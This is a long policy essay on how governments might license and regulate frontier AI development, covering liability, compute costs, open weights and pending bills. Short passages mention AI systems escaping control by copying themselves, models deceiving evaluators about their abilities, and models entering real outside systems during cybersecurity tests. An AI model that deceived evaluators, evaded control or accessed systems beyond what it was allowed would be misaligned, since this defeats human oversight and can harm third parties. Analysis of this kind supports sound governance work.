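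Foreseeability is a problem because negligence law generally makes people pay only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen, while developers often want their systems to find solutions no human would expect. C-Path, a program for analysing breast cancer, surprised pathologists by finding that the tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's prognosis better than the cancer cells themselves. A system that keeps learning after its release is even harder to predict. A court might treat what the system learned as a "superseding cause", a later event that frees the original wrongdoer from liability, which could leave the victim without compensation.

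IEET considers this problem less serious because courts can apply strict liability, or vicarious liability, under which one party is liable for what another does, as employers are for their staff. Scherer also cites the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who pointed out that anyone who introduces a new technology can foresee that it will injure someone, though perhaps not how or when. A court that requires only this general foresight will easily find it in an AI developer. The problem remains if the court requires foresight of how or when the injury would happen, and it has probably grown now that companies sell AI agents that carry out open-ended instructions on their own.

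Scherer distinguishes a loss of local control, in which the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, in which nobody can. If a warehouse robot stops responding to its owner's commands but the manufacturer can still switch it off, the loss is only local. The loss would be general if a program had copied itself to computers nobody could trace. Speed can also deprive people of control, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and share prices collapsed within minutes.

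A lawsuit cannot stop a system that is out of control, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no defendant who can pay. Scherer observes that the control problem does not make it harder to regulate development beforehand. The control problem is therefore an argument for licensing, although discreet and diffuse development weakens licensing more than any other instrument.

He argued that the damage might be smaller than it looked. In January 2014, Google had paid $500 million for the British AI company DeepMind, and other large technology companies were also investing heavily. He wrote that if computing power turned out to be crucial, only governments and large companies might be able to build the strongest systems for many years. He made that assumption when he proposed a statute based on certification and liability.

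### The cost of frontier development

Others expected AI development to stay cheap. McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, wrote that AI research was done by "institutions no richer than colleges" and could be done in a garage. He argued against bans because a nuclear bomb takes a lot of infrastructure and relatively few technologies, whereas there are many routes to advanced AI. He thought no treaty could be verified and a country would struggle to enforce a ban even on its own residents. Scherer thought McGinnis had, if anything, overstated the resources a contributor needed.

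In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for controlling very advanced AI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) wrote that cutting-edge research tends to need major investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect. They did not argue this strongly, and they repeated that very advanced AI would be much harder to detect than nuclear weapons.

McGinnis's argument does not hold for frontier AI in 2026, given how much developers spend. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than twenty times what it spent in all of 2023, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. Most universities spend less in a year than Anthropic spent in that quarter. Epoch AI puts the initial cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion.

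A single training run costs far less than a data centre, because the developer uses the chips for only part of their working life. According to Epoch AI's estimates, charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the run that produced GPT-4 in 2023. But the final run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training of models it released. In an earlier study of models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI attributed 29% to 49% of the development cost to staff.

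Few companies can pay such sums. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. In October, Willison (2026) compared leading models' scores on a broad index in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and the top entries came from Anthropic, Moonshot, OpenAI and Google. An authority that only wanted to know who might build the next frontier model would have few companies to track.

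### What outsiders can see

The data centres are also easy to find. They use as much power as small cities, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks their construction using satellite images and permits. Epoch AI first learns of a site from company announcements, news reports or social media, then estimates its power, computing capacity and cost. The largest site it knew of in mid-2026 was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that it has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, capital costs of $35 billion and the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. TechSpot describes how the same method was used to trace a site that Meta is building in New Albany, Ohio, where construction had already cost $18 billion.

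Outsiders can use satellite pictures to check a developer's claims. In April 2026, pictures published by Cleanview showed that the site of Fermi America's huge campus in Amarillo, Texas, was essentially unchanged two months after construction was due to resume. The method also works abroad, and Epoch AI used it in November to report on Huawei's Horinger data centre in China.

These estimates can conflict. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI lists New Carlisle as the first site to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis, another research firm, ranks it fourth. A disagreement of that size would matter to a court deciding whether a company had crossed a legal threshold, but it would matter little to an inspector who only needs to know where to go.

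A satellite image also shows nothing of what the chips are doing. If each of New Carlisle's 700,000 chips performed a million billion operations a second, the site would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 40 hours. Real training is less efficient, but it would still take only days. A company could train a frontier model in a building that everyone knows about, between two ordinary jobs, and nobody outside would notice. (How an authority might follow the computing itself is a matter for the section on registering computing power.)

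Companies at the frontier can therefore no longer develop AI discreetly. Less advanced development can still go unnoticed, as when a student adapts an existing model on a rented chip.

Frontier development is also fairly concentrated. Volunteers still improve the free libraries that every developer uses, but the trained model comes from one company, whose employees have contracts and whose managers decide what to train. A developer can split a training run among several data centres linked by fast cables, which makes the run harder to identify in overhead images. Epoch AI usually counts buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, so a run spread across three states would look like three separate projects. But spreading out the chips doesn't make them much cheaper, each site needs its own power supply, and the same company remains responsible for every site. A regulator would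 learn more from that company's records than from studying the buildings.

### Open weights, fine-tuning and distillation

Once an AI model exists, it can spread much more easily than a nuclear reactor. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long it takes for models the public can download to match the best closed models. It counted the days between the publication of a model's weights and the earlier release of the first publicly available closed model with the same score on an index of AI progress. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

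Other estimates vary with the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the gap narrowed from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. It also found that the gap was narrowest in January 2025, a month after *How far behind is open-source AI?* found it at its widest, so a difference of a few weeks means little.

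The private tests may be the better guide, since developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Both points suggest that the gap between the best open-weight model and the best model in existence is longer than three months, though that is still little time for a legislature to act. If a government placed strict conditions on a closed model today, people could probably download a model with similar abilities within a year, and perhaps by spring.

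An open-weight model can be too large to run on a laptop. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. A small company or a university department could rent that many. Smaller models need fewer chips and can still be dangerous. In an October report included in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3, one of these smaller models, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000.

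Anyone with the weights can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost, and it can stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Suppose a company publishes a model, a hobbyist retrains it so that it no longer refuses, a website offers the result to customers, and one of them uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The hobbyist may be anonymous, and the customer may be unable to pay damages. The original developer is rich and easy to find, but it can argue that the model was safe when it released it. Scherer foresaw this difficulty when he wrote about components whose designers never imagined the final system.

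In distillation, a developer puts a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This spreads the stronger model's abilities without anyone downloading it. From outside, distillation can look like ordinary use by a busy customer, and the company that runs the stronger model may be the only one able to detect it. Scherer described AI development as discrete, meaning that the parts of a system can be made separately without coordination, but did not consider cases like this one, where the company contributes unwillingly.

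Observers dispute how much distillation matters. American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI have all accused Chinese developers of it. After the American companies tightened their defences, there was a lack of major Chinese releases, which many people took as confirmation, according to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. Moonshot had replied that Kimi K3's progress came from original changes to its architecture. 佘 regards Kimi K3.1 Pro, which improved on K3 after the defences were in place, as the clearest counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend wholly on distillation.

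The argument counts against the claim that distillation explains everything, but it doesn't show that distillation played no part. A developer can keep using answers it collected earlier, and the new defences may not have blocked every attempt. Followers also have other ways to save money. Epoch AI notes that most research spending goes on finding out what works, so a competitor who learns this from the leaders could repeat their results for a fraction of the cost. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Yet one Chinese company has come within about three months of the frontier.

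Development is thus diffuse only behind the frontier, where thousands of people can modify and share models that a few companies have made. It is discrete everywhere, because different parties make the parts of a system separately. Even frontier developers rely on outside libraries and chips, and other people build products with their finished models. A licence for the first developer does not cover the later stages, and in a lawsuit each participant can blame the others.

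### Opacity inside the companies

Scherer hoped that legislation could reduce opacity by making companies publish their code and specifications, or that tax breaks and limits on liability could encourage them to do so. This would help less with today's models, because their behaviour depends mostly on their weights, which are billions of numbers, and experts can't tell what a model will do by reading them. Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, but an inspector would still have to find out what the model does largely by testing it.

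AI companies can also still keep the size of their training runs secret. In mid-2026, the largest run for which Epoch AI had a figure was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so larger runs have very probably taken place since its release without enough public information for an estimate. Outsiders can find a company's data centre in a satellite image and still not know how much computing was used to train its newest model.

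Models that a company uses before release, or never releases, are the least visible of all. Developers train some models only as experiments, and may use others internally to write code or help with research for weeks or months before any customer sees them. A rule that applies only once a product goes on sale does not cover this period, even though a model could already escape its operators' control or be stolen. Certification usually comes too late as well, because a company has no reason to seek a certificate for something it isn't selling.

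An inspector depends on what the developer chooses to reveal. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that regulation may fail if the people it covers follow only the letter of the law and privately consider it a nuisance. This is a particular risk with inspections, because a developer can answer every question truthfully without mentioning an experiment that the inspector didn't ask about.

IEET considered diffuseness and opacity the most serious of the four features. The growth of the large companies has since made diffuseness less of a problem at the frontier, but opacity remains a problem there and has probably become worse. In *Radical Optionality*, a recent paper on governing powerful AI, Winter and Bullock still expect effective regulation to be unusually difficult, even compared with regulating earlier emerging technologies.

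### Moving abroad

Scherer wrote that AI work needed so little infrastructure that firms could move it to another country if one country's rules became too intrusive, and that many probably would. He thought state laws would have even less effect than national ones. McGinnis argued that if the United States gave up powerful AI, hostile governments would have more reason to develop it.

The first half of this argument is weaker than it once was. A company cannot move a $38 billion data centre overseas, and although developers can turn empty land into a working site in under two years, any new site needs a great deal of electricity. Companies have proposed more than 70 gigawatt-scale sites in the United States, according to Cleanview. Three of the four companies at the top of Willison's comparison have their headquarters in California, so a single state can now regulate a large part of frontier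 AI development.

Developers can build their next data centre in another country, and a copy of a model's weights can cross a border in hours. But moving may not exempt them from American law if they want American customers. For example, a developer that does not release its models' weights could move its laboratory abroad, but if it kept selling in New York, it would still have to file that state's disclosure statement.

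A state has much less power over a company that gives its model away. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, is based in Beijing and did not have to move to escape American rules. New York could perhaps stop it from selling access to Kimi in the state, but people there could still download the weights from a server abroad and run the model themselves. If one of them used it to commit fraud, the victim could sue Moonshot in New York, but might have to ask a Chinese court to make the company pay.

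## Licensing developers and models

The few companies at the frontier are now easy to identify, so a government could require them to obtain a licence. Under ordinary law, officials who want to stop a product have to show that it breaks a rule. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes reversing this burden of proof, so that a high-risk system is unlawful until its provider has justified it. A licensing requirement would therefore block a model when the evidence about its dangers is inconclusive, which will often be the case because today's models are so opaque.

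### Developers, models and uses

A developer licence works like a banking licence. The authority first examines the company's managers, security and procedures. The licence then covers whatever the company does within its terms, including experiments the public never hears about, but a well-run company can still train a dangerous model.

A model licence covers a single product, as drug approval does. The authority can examine the product itself instead of inferring its safety from the company's practices. However, a developer may release several models a year and change each one many times, so the authority has to decide which changes need a new application.

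A use licence covers what somebody does with a system. In Malgieri and Pasquale's example, a government might license a specialised facial recognition database of terrorists but refuse to let anyone use the same technology to fine speeding drivers or look for benefit fraud. They would require licences in the areas that the European Union's draft AI Act listed as high-risk, such as hiring, education, policing and border control. Use licences would preserve the most valuable uses of a technology that a government might otherwise ban. They would do little to stop fraudsters from using general-purpose models, because fraudsters would not apply for a licence.

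A government could require more than one of these licences. A company might need a developer licence to train a model and a model licence to release it. A hospital might then need a use licence before it could use the model to help diagnose patients.

### From application to suspension

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) describes one licence to develop the most capable models and another to deploy them widely. To get a development licence, a company might have to show that it can protect the model's weights from theft, keeps a register of safety incidents and has assessed the risks of the planned training run. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 94% agreed at least somewhat that developers of very advanced AI should assess risks before training, and 98% that they should do so before deployment.

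Training can take several months, and developers often save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, to see how the run is going. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that the law might require safety tests on checkpoints too, in case a dangerous ability appears long before the run ends.

The company would need a licence to deploy the finished model. Its application would describe what dangerous things the model can do, such as helping to design a biological weapon, and how reliably the model does what its developer and users intend. Reliability may be harder to test, partly because a model may deceive its evaluators about its abilities. Outside experts would run their own tests, and they would need enough time and access, since a shallow audit can give false assurance.

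The authority then needs a rule for turning the results into a decision. Anderljung and colleagues would let developers release a model without extra restrictions if severe risks were very unlikely, and would otherwise match the safeguards to the risk. But there is no agreed scale for that risk. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that American regulators sort nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards, but have nothing similar for AI. The proposal would give federal agencies and national laboratories six months to publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

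A licence also imposes duties after release. If users discovered a capability the developer had missed, the developer would have to reassess the risks and update the safeguards. For serious breaches, the authority could withdraw the licence, as financial regulators do with banks, though this would do little to restrict a model whose weights the developer had already published.

Suspension can also hurt users. In early 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale report that many users suffered emotional distress, although they think the authority was right to act. They conclude that officials should decide before a product reaches the market, when nobody yet depends on it. Deciding earlier would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a licensing authority would face the same dilemma whenever it found a serious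 fault in a product it had approved.

### Proposals and bills

Andrew Tutt's article *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm, and keep some off the market until trials had shown they were safe and effective. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for a similar agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*.

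The same year, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published the outline of a law. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how approval of frontier models could work, quotes its licensing terms. Developers would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents, and the regulator could audit applicants. These terms mostly concern a company's procedures and do not state how safe a model has to be.

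Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious about timing. They wrote in 2023 that licensing was warranted only for the riskiest activities and might overburden the developers of existing models. They wanted governments to start with safety standards and better information, and to add licences if models came to threaten public safety on a large scale. Models have since become far more capable, so this condition is much closer to being met, if it has not been met already.

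Malgieri and Pasquale are less concerned with catastrophes than with unfair or inaccurate decisions about ordinary people. Under their proposal, licence applicants would have to show that a system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate to its purpose and open to correction. A lender, for example, might have to prove to an authorised testing body that its credit scores did not depend on ethnic origin. The company would publish its justification or a summary of it, and licence fees could help fund the regulator. The duty might apply first to the largest companies, for instance those whose systems affect more than a million people.

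Blumenthal and Hawley's later bill would require much less than their outline. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these systems would have to take part and give the department whatever it needed for the testing, which could include code, training data and weights. Deploying a system without meeting these duties would be illegal and carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

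The bill does not set a standard that a model must meet before release. The department would send the developer a report on the risks, but a developer that had cooperated fully could release the model whatever the report found. The department might still be able to delay a release, because a developer could not deploy the model until it had supplied the requested material. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) therefore calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly turn into active regulation. The bill's text partly supports this, since the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days, including licensing requirements.

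Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. Marsha Blackburn, who sits on that committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her support might be enough to get the bill considered, though industry opposition could still stop it. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists the original referral to the committee as the latest action.

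In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter law that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders's office, defines this as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2025 bill. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

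After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, which amounts to a developer licence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, so the bill would license models too. Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) adds that the head of the department would have complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure and could change the threshold. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison.

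ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. The Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' concern about superintelligence, preferred a more measured approach. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. After the Democrats' gains in the November elections, Wilkins said the bill was gaining support, though it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would back it.

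Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027. A separate Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, September 2026). According to Koonin's paper for the Hoover Institution, President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing was a scaled-back version of a draft he had withdrawn. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

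### China's filing procedure

China's filing procedure for generative AI services works much like a licence. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in 2023. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The measures do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

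A technical standard of February 2024 set out what the assessment should contain. The company had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. Many of the risks the standard listed were political, such as inciting people to overthrow the state. Others included discrimination and breaches of privacy. The standard did not require anyone to test whether a model could break into computer networks.

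Chinese law distinguishes a filing from an administrative permit, which the measures mention separately. But officials examine the material before they accept a filing, and companies wait for the result. Baidu and several rivals all opened their chatbots to the general public on 31 August 2023, after the authorities had cleared them. By the end of 2024, the administration's published list contained 302 services. Officials can keep a service from launching by not completing its filing, which in effect gives them the power to refuse a licence. That power covers only public services in China, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without filing anything.

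### Drug trials and model tests

Most of these proposals borrow from the approval of medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as requiring a minimum of experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on them. A drug maker usually tests a drug on progressively larger groups of people, compares patients who take it with patients who don't, and sends the results to the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell find several reasons why simply copying this approach would not suit frontier AI.

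A drug trial supports a prediction about future patients. If a share p of patients have a harmful reaction to the drug, the chance that none of n trial patients has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So if none of 3,000 patients has liver failure, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The calculation assumes that future patients will resemble those in the trial and take the same drug.

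An evaluator can also put 3,000 dangerous requests to a model and record 3,000 refusals. But the formula applies only to requests like the ones in the test, and a criminal will look for different ones. Patients, by contrast, don't try to make a drug fail. Even if the failure rate were 1 in 1,000, someone who tried 10,000 independent wordings could expect about ten answers, and might need only one.

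An AI model is also harder to define as a product than a drug is. A pill has the same ingredients in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a developer can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights, by connecting it to the internet or letting it run for days without supervision. Customers may also fine-tune it. Approval of only the tested version would soon be out of date, but regulators would have little evidence to justify approving every later version in advance.

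Carpenter and Ezell also point to Knightian uncertainty about the possible harms, meaning that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an outcome. Doctors have a fair idea of what a failing liver looks like and how to measure it, but a regulator estimating the chance of a model escaping human control would have few past cases to count. They also note that the risks may spread beyond a model's users. A drug mostly harms the people who take it, whereas a model that helped someone write a computer virus could harm people who had never used it.

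Some AI tests can be designed more like drug trials. Anderljung and colleagues argue that a capability is dangerous only if it makes the risk of harm significantly higher than it would be without the model. An evaluator could test this by giving half of a group of volunteers the model and the other half only a search engine, then asking both halves to plan a harmless task that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. The volunteers with only a search engine would be the control group that most model tests lack, though the test would not measure how often a real attacker would succeed.

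The comparison with drug approval works better for use licences. A lender's scoring system has one task and a known population of applicants, and the regulator can later check its predictions against who repaid their loans. The regulator could evaluate such a system roughly as a drug regulator evaluates a drug for a particular disease. Regulators have the weakest evidence about general-purpose models and rare catastrophes, where supporters of frontier licences most want protection.

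### Harm before release

Drug regulation also starts long before a drug goes on sale, since an ethics review board has to approve each trial in advance. A licence that applied only to the release of AI models would not cover the stage before release, when the developer knows least about what it has made.

Events in 2026 showed that models can cause harm during testing. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. A release licence would not have prevented this, because no customer was involved. Even if the authority had already approved a model for sale, the approval would not have covered the developer's own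 tests.

A development licence might not have prevented the incident either. An official reading the test plan would have seen a description of an isolated simulation, because the mistake was made in carrying out the plan. To catch such a mistake, the licence would need to set conditions on how developers isolate their tests and have inspectors or a second team check the connections. It could also require developers to report incidents immediately, which would at least warn other companies running similar tests.

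In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues argued for regulating development because of the risks of theft and internal use. They cite the leak of LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared only with approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted its weights on several websites.

The proposals and rules differ widely in the stages they cover.

| | Before training | Before internal use | Before release |
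|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Possibly a development licence | Conditions of that licence | Deployment licence |
| Malgieri and Pasquale | No permission | Only if the use is high-risk | Licence for high-risk systems |
| 2025 bill in the U.S. Senate | Duty to join federal testing, but not to wait for results | No permission | Illegal for developers that have not cooperated |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, as Roll Call and Stan describe it | Charter and development plan | Charter | Final approval |
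| China's measures | No permission | No permission | Filing, for services to the public |

The 2025 bill defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". A company could therefore use a model internally for a year without breaking the ban on deployment. It would still have to take part in the testing programme, because the bill counts anyone who takes steps to begin a covered training run as a developer. But the bill doesn't require developers to report incidents on their own initiative.

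Internal use has become more important now that companies use models to build their successors. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is generally wary of new regulation, finds it more practical to require developers to evaluate a model before using it for this work than to ban AI systems from improving themselves. It is unclear, for example, whether such a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training program. But Lorica also asks who would set the evaluation criteria and decide whether a model had met them.

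An authority that decides before training has less evidence because it can't yet test the model. It can judge only the developer's precautions and its forecast of what the model will be able to do. If the authority waits until release, it can test the finished model, but someone may already have stolen or misused it. A licence could instead require security measures before training and evidence about the model's abilities before internal use and release. It would also have to allow tests for dangerous capabilities under strict conditions, since they produce much of the evidence for the later decisions.

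Other industries have similar arrangements. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate and fly under restrictions, even for test flights. Most people who possess certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, pass a security assessment and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues cite both as precedents for regulating research. Aircraft and germs are easier to inspect than computations, but both schemes show that a government can regulate an experiment without first deciding whether its product may be sold.

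### Large companies and the regulator

Critics worry that licensing would protect the companies that already dominate the market. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) compare licensing to nuclear non-proliferation and argue that it would benefit only incumbents. If the tests and paperwork for a licence cost $20 million, for example, that would equal 0.4% of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's research computing bill for 2024, but 40% of a start-up's $50 million budget.

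A high threshold for licensing would exempt start-ups, which could not afford to train a frontier model anyway. Malgieri and Pasquale cite European and American laws that apply only above a certain number of users, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller applicants. These measures do least for companies that are big enough to need a licence but much poorer than the leaders. An exemption for small firms also leaves some risks unregulated, as Malgieri and Pasquale acknowledge, because a start-up can sell a harmful system for grading students.

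Altman's support for licences raised suspicions about his motives, since a leading company might like a rule that kept out its competitors. It might also support licensing because it feared being undercut by less careful rivals. The company's motive does not determine whether the rule would make the public safer.

Companies could also gain too much influence over the regulator, which economists call regulatory capture. Officials who know less than the developers must rely on them for explanations, and some officials may hope to work for them later. Anderljung and colleagues recommend hiring experts, consulting a wide range of groups, rotating staff and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. Licence fees could pay for the experts, as drug companies' fees help to fund the FDA. But a regulator that got most of its money from four or five developers might hesitate to refuse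 one of them a licence.

In the United States, free speech is another ground for challenging a licensing requirement. Malgieri and Pasquale compare licences to the parade permits that cities require to balance marchers' rights against public safety. They cite an Illinois case against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, in which the court did not apply the strictest constitutional test to a biometric privacy law. That law restricted the use of people's faces, so the case gives limited guidance on whether an authority could forbid a company from publishing a model's weights.

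### Missing standards

A licensing authority needs to know what counts as safe enough. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that tests for dangerous capabilities were at an early stage and often depended on the evaluator's judgement. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, asked whether governments had the technical and institutional means to implement disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Stanford HAI's summary of the article, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, says licensing would require a dedicated agency and clear criteria for applicants or tests, and these would take months or even years to establish.

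At worst, a licensing requirement could make the public less safe by keeping poorer organisations from doing useful safety research. Alternatives such as auditing and disclosure rules share many of licensing's problems. An auditor also needs a standard to audit against, and a disclosure rule is of little use if officials can't interpret what companies disclose. A government that replaced licensing with either would still have to hire experts and develop tests.

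The 2025 bill would give the Department of Energy only 90 days and no new money to set up its programme. The department would not have to decide which models were safe enough until it had gathered some results. This would avoid fixing a poor standard in law, but in the meantime a developer could release a model that had done badly in the tests. Anderljung and colleagues also warned that premature rules might become rigid, and wanted regular updates with technical advice. Congress could put the broad duties in the law and let the agency revise the tests.

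### Open-weight and foreign models

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that governments could not enforce a licence. This and their claim that a licence would entrench large companies can both be true if law-abiding start-ups give up while criminals and foreign developers carry on without one. The two claims would conflict if nobody obeyed the rule, because it would then not keep competitors out.

Regulators could most realistically enforce a licence against companies that need American customers, since few could risk losing the right to sell their products. A licence would do little to constrain a foreign company such as Moonshot that gives its models away, as is also true of New York's filing duty.

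The authority could also forbid American businesses from offering an unlicensed model to their customers. Most large businesses would probably comply, which would reduce accidental harm and careless use, but someone planning a cyberattack would still download the model. The ban would also affect university researchers and small companies that rely on open-weight models because they can study and adapt them cheaply.

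A licence on closed models would mainly delay determined criminals, probably by less than a year, because open-weight models catch up quickly. During that time, the developer could, for example, let software companies use the unreleased model to find flaws in their products, so that hospitals and banks could install the fixes before attackers had a comparable tool. If nobody prepared, the licence would postpone attacks without making them less harmful.

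## Licensed evaluators and the power to block a model

A government that licenses models needs officials who can test them and a standard for deciding which are safe enough. It can hand much of this work to private inspectors and license the inspectors instead of the developers. A company must then hire a government-approved inspector, but it doesn't need permission to train or release a model.

### Regulatory markets

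Hadfield and Clark proposed a general scheme of this kind in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who was also working with OpenAI, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that legislatures and agencies lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that the technology changes faster than governments can respond. Companies have that knowledge, but if they regulate themselves, voters have no say in questions of value, such as how much unfairness to accept in return for efficiency.

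For software that screens job applicants, for example, the government first sets the outcome it wants, such as that the software must not disadvantage protected groups without justification. Private regulators then apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve that outcome. Employers who use such software must hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one. The regulator writes the detailed requirements, checks whether the employer meets them and penalises breaches. The government supervises the regulators and can withdraw the licence of one whose clients keep discriminating.

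Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better inspection methods. A private regulator of banks, for example, might build software that constantly samples its clients' transactions, which a public agency would be unlikely to develop. The same firm could also hold licences in many countries, each of which would set its own required outcomes. They do not think the scheme would suit every problem.

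Licensing private regulators suits problems where the government can count the results, such as fraudulent payments or car accidents. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose a private regulator supervises five frontier developers for ten years without a catastrophe. Under the formula used in drug trials, p ≈ 3/n, a clean record over those 50 company-years is compatible with a risk of up to about 6% per company per year. A careless regulator could easily have the same record as a careful one. To tell them apart, the government would have to judge their methods, which takes some of the expertise it hoped the regulators would supply.

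### The FRONTIER Act

Fathom, which promotes this approach, calls the private inspectors "independent verification organisations". *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner by one of Fathom's members, describes bills, studies and pilot schemes from California to Connecticut. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, brought the idea to the U.S. Congress in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

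According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), they introduced the bill on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party, and the House referred it to two committees. It had gone no further by early September. That month, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) cited sources who thought only a different bill, which three senators were still writing, had a chance before 2027.

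The FRONTIER Act covers developers that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It classes a developer as "large" if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, called a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor needs no licence and only checks whether the company has followed its framework. A company could therefore pass with a framework that meets the government's minimum requirements but does little to reduce those risks.

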